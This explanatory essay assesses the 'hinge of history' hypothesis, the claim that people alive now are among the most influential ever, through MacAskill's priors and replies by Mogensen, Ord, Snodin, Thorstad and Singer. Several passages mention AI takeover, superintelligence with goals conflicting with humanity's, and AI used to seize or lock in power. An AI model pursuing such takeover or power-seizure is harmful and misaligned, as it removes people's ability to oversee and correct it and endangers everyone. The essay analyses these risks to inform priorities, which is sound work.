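The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people alive now have extraordinary influence over the future. "We live during the hinge of history", he wrote in 2011. If we act wisely in the next few centuries, he thought, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and our descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the universe's history, because we could still ruin everything that might follow.

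Parfit gave little argument for this. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to make the claim precise enough to assess and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true.

### Spending now or saving for later

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources then, instead of investing it. Expected good is the sum of the good that each possible result would do, weighted by its probability. Investing includes saving money and winning over other people who want to do good.

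He chose this definition because it bears on whether to spend money now or save it for later. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in 200 years. If the world economy grows at 4%, the money also becomes about seven times as large a share of it. A civilisation that lasts for billions of years would lose very little from a delay of two centuries, so people who want to improve the distant future seem to have a good reason to save. They should spend now only if today's opportunities would do more good than later ones could with 17,000 times the money.

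On this definition, influence depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it lived at a pivotal time without having much influence. Influence also varies among people alive at the same time. MacAskill mentions a farmer in the Central African Republic, who may lack the opportunities that make this century influential for someone else.

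His version of the hinge of history hypothesis is that we are among the very most influential people (the top million, for example) out of the astronomical number who will ever live.

### One in a million trillion

MacAskill's first argument uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule behind the doomsday argument. Suppose people settle 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, and a trillion trillion people are still to come. If you are equally likely to be any of them, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, your chance is still just one in 100 million.

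Overcoming such a low prior takes evidence with a large Bayes factor, the number that Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. MacAskill says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. Fifteen independent trials with that result would together be enough. But the arguments that AI will soon decide the future are not independent, and a single mistake about how AI research works could undermine most of them.

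He is also suspicious of the hypothesis because bad reasoning could easily lead people to believe it. People notice the events around them more than events in the distant past or future, and those who want governments to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger. More than 2,200 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The resulting dynasty lasted about fifteen years, although the idea of a unified China lasted much longer.

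An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), quantifies this problem. If people in one of every hundred centuries would have seemingly good evidence that theirs was the most influential time, even though it was not, then our having such evidence gives a Bayes factor of at most 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. After also considering ways the present really is unusual, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up".

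### Choosing a different prior

Mogensen objects that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's hypothesis includes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future. If we knew the hypothesis was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, so preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit thought the present was decisive because our survival is in doubt.

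Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is vast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, the million most influential people from now on must all be alive today, and your chance of being one of them is 1 in 7,700. Multiplying by 10% gives an overall prior of at least 1 in 77,000, however many people there might be if humanity survives. MacAskill's prior for a trillion trillion people is more than ten trillion times smaller.

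This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the hinge hypothesis is astronomically improbable but extinction is a real possibility. But nearly all of Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 figure comes from the case in which humanity dies out. Parfit also seems to have believed that if we survive, we will have been far more influential than the trillions of people who follow. This reply does not make that claim more probable.

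In a comment on the 2019 version, Toby Ord argues that the prior should favour early times, because extinction, or an event that permanently fixes one group's values, can't happen later if it has already happened. Suppose each century has the same unknown chance of such an event. Our species has survived about 2,000 centuries without one, so a standard rule for estimating unknown chances gives about 1 in 2,000 for the next, or 1 in 4,000 on a variant that Ord prefers. But Ord thinks we should count lives instead of years, because recent centuries contain far more people. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% on the variant.

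MacAskill answered that similar reasoning gives silly results elsewhere. For example, the first person born would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they knew billions of others were coming. Ord replied that he would use the rule only when an early event can prevent later ones, or when nobody knows how many people there will be. He added that MacAskill's prior implies that extinction this century is almost impossible, which is a strong conclusion to reach without considering evidence about specific threats such as weapons or diseases.

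Ord seems right about that, but his prior is the probability that something decisive happens, while MacAskill's is the probability that particular people are among those best placed to do something about it. A decisive event that nobody could foresee or prevent would not make anyone influential in MacAskill's sense.

Other critics reply that our position is surprising mainly because we are early, and that being influential adds little to the surprise. About 7% of the people born so far are alive today, so if the most influential people live early in history, being alive at the same time as them is only about fifteen times as surprising as being among the first 117 billion people. If a trillion trillion people will eventually live, the prior probability of being that early was about 1 in 9 trillion. But we already know how many people came before us, so most of the improbability comes from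 combining that fact with a very long future. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), being early is no reason to doubt a long future, so someone who accepts it has only the factor of fifteen left to explain.

Early people may also be influential for ordinary reasons. A small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than a civilisation spread across many stars, and early people can affect everyone who comes after them. MacAskill partly agrees. Each person today, he notes, controls an unusually large share of civilisation's resources and can communicate with almost anyone instantly, whereas a message to even the nearest star takes four years. He thinks we should greatly raise our estimate of our influence because we live on a single planet. Being born early matters less in itself, because the first person ever born has only about twice as many lives ahead of them as the person in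 the middle of the sequence of births.

But people might live mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, so these reasons apply almost equally to many future centuries. Someone deciding whether to save needs to compare the present with the times when their savings could be spent. Ben Snodin suggests in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* that if one 20-year period in the next thousand years is the best time to spend, the prior probability that we are living in it is 1 in 50. That is low enough to justify some scepticism but not to settle the question.

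The table compares these priors. They concern somewhat different claims, but any of them might be a starting point for deciding how seriously to take Parfit's remark.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| You are in the top million of a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10^18 | about 10^17 |
| You are in the top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
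| You are in the top million from now on, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | at least 1 in 77,000 | at most about 8,600 |
| This is the best 20-year period for spending in the next thousand years (Snodin) | 1 in 50 | about 5 |
| A decisive event happens this century (Ord) | 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 | about 2 to 4 |

The low priors also count against MacAskill's advice to save. If $1,000 saved today could do thousands of times as much good as $1,000 spent by people in the future, people alive now would have extraordinary influence through their savings. His definition of influence excludes this kind, but influence through saving would be just as surprising as any other.

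### Whether later generations have more influence

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that people's influence has grown over time as they have learned more. Since our descendants will know even more, he concludes that we should expect the most influential people to live after us.

MacAskill considers a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew spontaneously in piles of straw. This person knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival, and could not have stopped an asteroid or a supervolcano anyway. They probably also thought slavery was natural and torture was a fitting punishment for heresy. If they had wanted to help the distant future, we would prefer that they had left their money to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less obviously, of someone in 1970, when nobody had yet worked out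 that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter.

Our own ignorance may look just as bad to our descendants. For example, we don't know how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, or how to weigh a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount of good. If we are badly mistaken about ethics, even our best efforts might do harm.

Mogensen notices a tension between the two arguments. The second assumes that we have more influence than any earlier generation. But at least 100 billion people have lived, so by the reasoning in the first argument, your chance of being among the million most influential people so far is at most 1 in 100,000.

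Mogensen's main complaint is that the definition of influence is ambiguous. MacAskill defines influence by how much good people *can* do. But someone in 1600 with terrible moral views could still have done good things, and was only less likely to choose them. Mogensen suggests asking instead how much good people would have done if they had tried to do as much as possible, given their own beliefs. We would then judge the results by our own beliefs.

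He finds the line between spending and investing harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investing, but seems to count changing a society's values through its religious institutions as spending. If investing were defined as anything done for the sake of the distant future, then people who care most about the distant future should always invest, whether or not we live at the hinge of history.

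Mogensen adds that a rising trend in influence does not show that people should save. Suppose that a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600, whether spent or invested, and does 10 units today either way. Influence would have risen tenfold, but saving would still be no better than spending. To decide between them, we would have to know how the difference between the good done by saving and by spending had changed, and MacAskill doesn't compare the two.

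These objections weaken the argument as a guide to saving. They don't refute the observation that people in 1600 would have done a poor job of helping us, but that observation depends partly on there having been moral progress. Snodin has some sympathy for the view that values merely go in and out of fashion. If so, recent societies seem better to us only because their values are closer to ours. Someone who believed that would have less reason to trust later generations with their money.

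### Decisions that close off later ones

In 2020 MacAskill could reasonably assume that people would keep learning for centuries and could correct our mistakes. An intelligence explosion might remove that opportunity. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States would drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

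People would not think ten times faster during such a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some of the decisions would also be hard to reverse:

- A dictator with an army of loyal robots would no longer need the support of soldiers who might change sides.
- A regime could copy its values into AI systems that never waver, and so preserve them indefinitely.
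- The first groups to settle other star systems might keep them for good, if settled systems are easier to defend than to attack.

Each of these would reduce the influence of people who come later, and so weaken the case for saving. Money invested at 5% grows 17,000-fold in 200 years but only about 1.6-fold in ten. If a small group takes permanent control ten years from now, savings that their owners planned to spend in 2226 may do no good.

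MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some opportunities will disappear before superintelligent AI can advise us on how to use them. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources that superintelligence makes available to a 20% chance of getting everything. They could therefore agree to share before either has won, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterward. AI researchers can influence companies now by refusing to work for reckless ones, and will lose most of that power when AI can do their jobs.

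These examples suggest that some people's influence could peak within a few years, but they do not establish that those people would be the most influential ever. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe many separate decisions and reject the idea that everything depends on whether the first superintelligence shares our goals. Later generations might be able to revise some of those decisions.

### MacAskill's change of mind

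Their paper is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's earlier view. In 2020 he thought the arguments that AI would soon lock in the future's values were informal and too weak to overcome the prior. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he now takes a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously because of how two ways of forecasting had performed. One assumes that broad historical trends will continue and that our time is not special, while the other tries to understand the forces at work. He thought the second had better predicted the spread of Covid, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

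He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better, since researchers could now test how well AI systems do machine learning research. And he thought the next five to ten years were special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

Four successful forecasts can't provide a Bayes factor of ten million, and predicting the price of solar panels is very different from predicting what will matter in a billion years. MacAskill kept no formal record of the comparison, and he acknowledged that people with the best forecasting records mostly disagree with him about AI. So if his original prior was right, he should still doubt that we are among the most influential people ever. His change of mind makes more sense if he now gives that prior less weight, or if he is claiming only that the next decade matters far more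 than the ones after it. That narrower claim needs much less evidence and is enough to justify acting now.

### When events move too fast to steer

An intelligence explosion could also make it harder for people to influence the future deliberately. MacAskill argued in 2020 that rapid change takes away an advantage of people who care about the distant future. In a stable world, they can start projects that take a century to produce results, which few others will fund. When technology changes unpredictably, such projects are likely to fail.

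The same problem could arise over a few years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It suggests that later automation would probably lead to slower change, giving institutions more warning and more time to get help from AI. The note estimates that if AI does not take over, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power.

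A person who could lower the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers might manage this, because the danger would be greater and fewer people would be working on it. Donors probably could not, since it takes time to turn money into trained staff. Forethought thinks people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, have the best opportunities if automation is more than ten years away.

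These estimates rest heavily on judgement, but they illustrate why an event's stakes are a poor measure of anyone's influence over it. If a company's AI systems went from helping with research to outthinking governments in three months, the stakes might be the highest in history, but hardly anyone outside the company would have time to respond. Most of the influence might then belong to the people who, several years earlier, had written the laws, trained the systems or chosen the company's leaders.

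This influence would also be very unevenly distributed. Billions of people are alive this century, but only a few have a direct say in how companies train AI models or what governments require of them. Others can vote, choose their employers or give money. These choices may matter more than usual now, but for most people the effect will be small.

### High risk now and low risk later

People often argue that the present is influential because the risk of extinction is high. Thorstad argues that high risk makes acting now more valuable only if the risk later falls. If it stays high, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so preventing one disaster gains little.

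A simple model, in which every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, shows how much depends on this. The table gives the expected gain, in years of survival, from lowering this century's risk by one percentage point.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 5 years |
| 1% for ever | 100 years |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.01% | about 1,350 years |
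| 20% for fifty centuries, then 0.01% | about 5 years |

In the first two rows, the same reduction in risk is worth twenty times as much when the permanent risk is lower. High risk makes our actions extremely valuable only if that risk will soon end. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity is very unlikely to reach the safe period, so almost all the benefit of that period disappears.

Believers in a hinge of history therefore have to explain what will make the future so much safer. Parfit's answer was that we will spread to other planets. This would help against asteroids, but MacAskill points out that the chance of a large one hitting Earth is only about one in a hundred million a year. He cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, with almost two-thirds of that risk from AI whose goals conflict with ours. A superintelligence that could kill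 everyone on Earth could probably also kill people living on Mars.

Superintelligence might make the future safer, for example by detecting every attempt to build a biological weapon. But to keep the risk at 0.01% per century for a million years, something would have to keep preventing disasters for all that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that better surveillance could stop terrorists but also help authoritarian governments find dissenters. Some ways to end the dangerous period might therefore give someone permanent power, which is one of the outcomes we want to prevent.

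The enormous gain in the third row could also make almost any sacrifice seem worthwhile. In 2021, the philosopher Peter Singer warned that belief in a decisive moment can make present suffering look trivial and be used to excuse nearly anything done to secure the future. He recalled that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes by appealing to communism as the goal of history. Singer did not accuse believers in the hinge of history of wanting atrocities, but he noted that Marx had not foreseen what others would do in his name.

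An AI company could use similar reasoning to justify cutting corners on safety, arguing that it must reach superintelligence before someone worse does. The hinge hypothesis does not support this, because even if the moment is decisive, the company could be wrong about which action would help. Singer recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also benefit people alive now and in the near future. He thought that helping people escape poverty and get an education was as likely as almost anything else to improve the future if we are at the hinge of history, and would still be worth doing if we are not.
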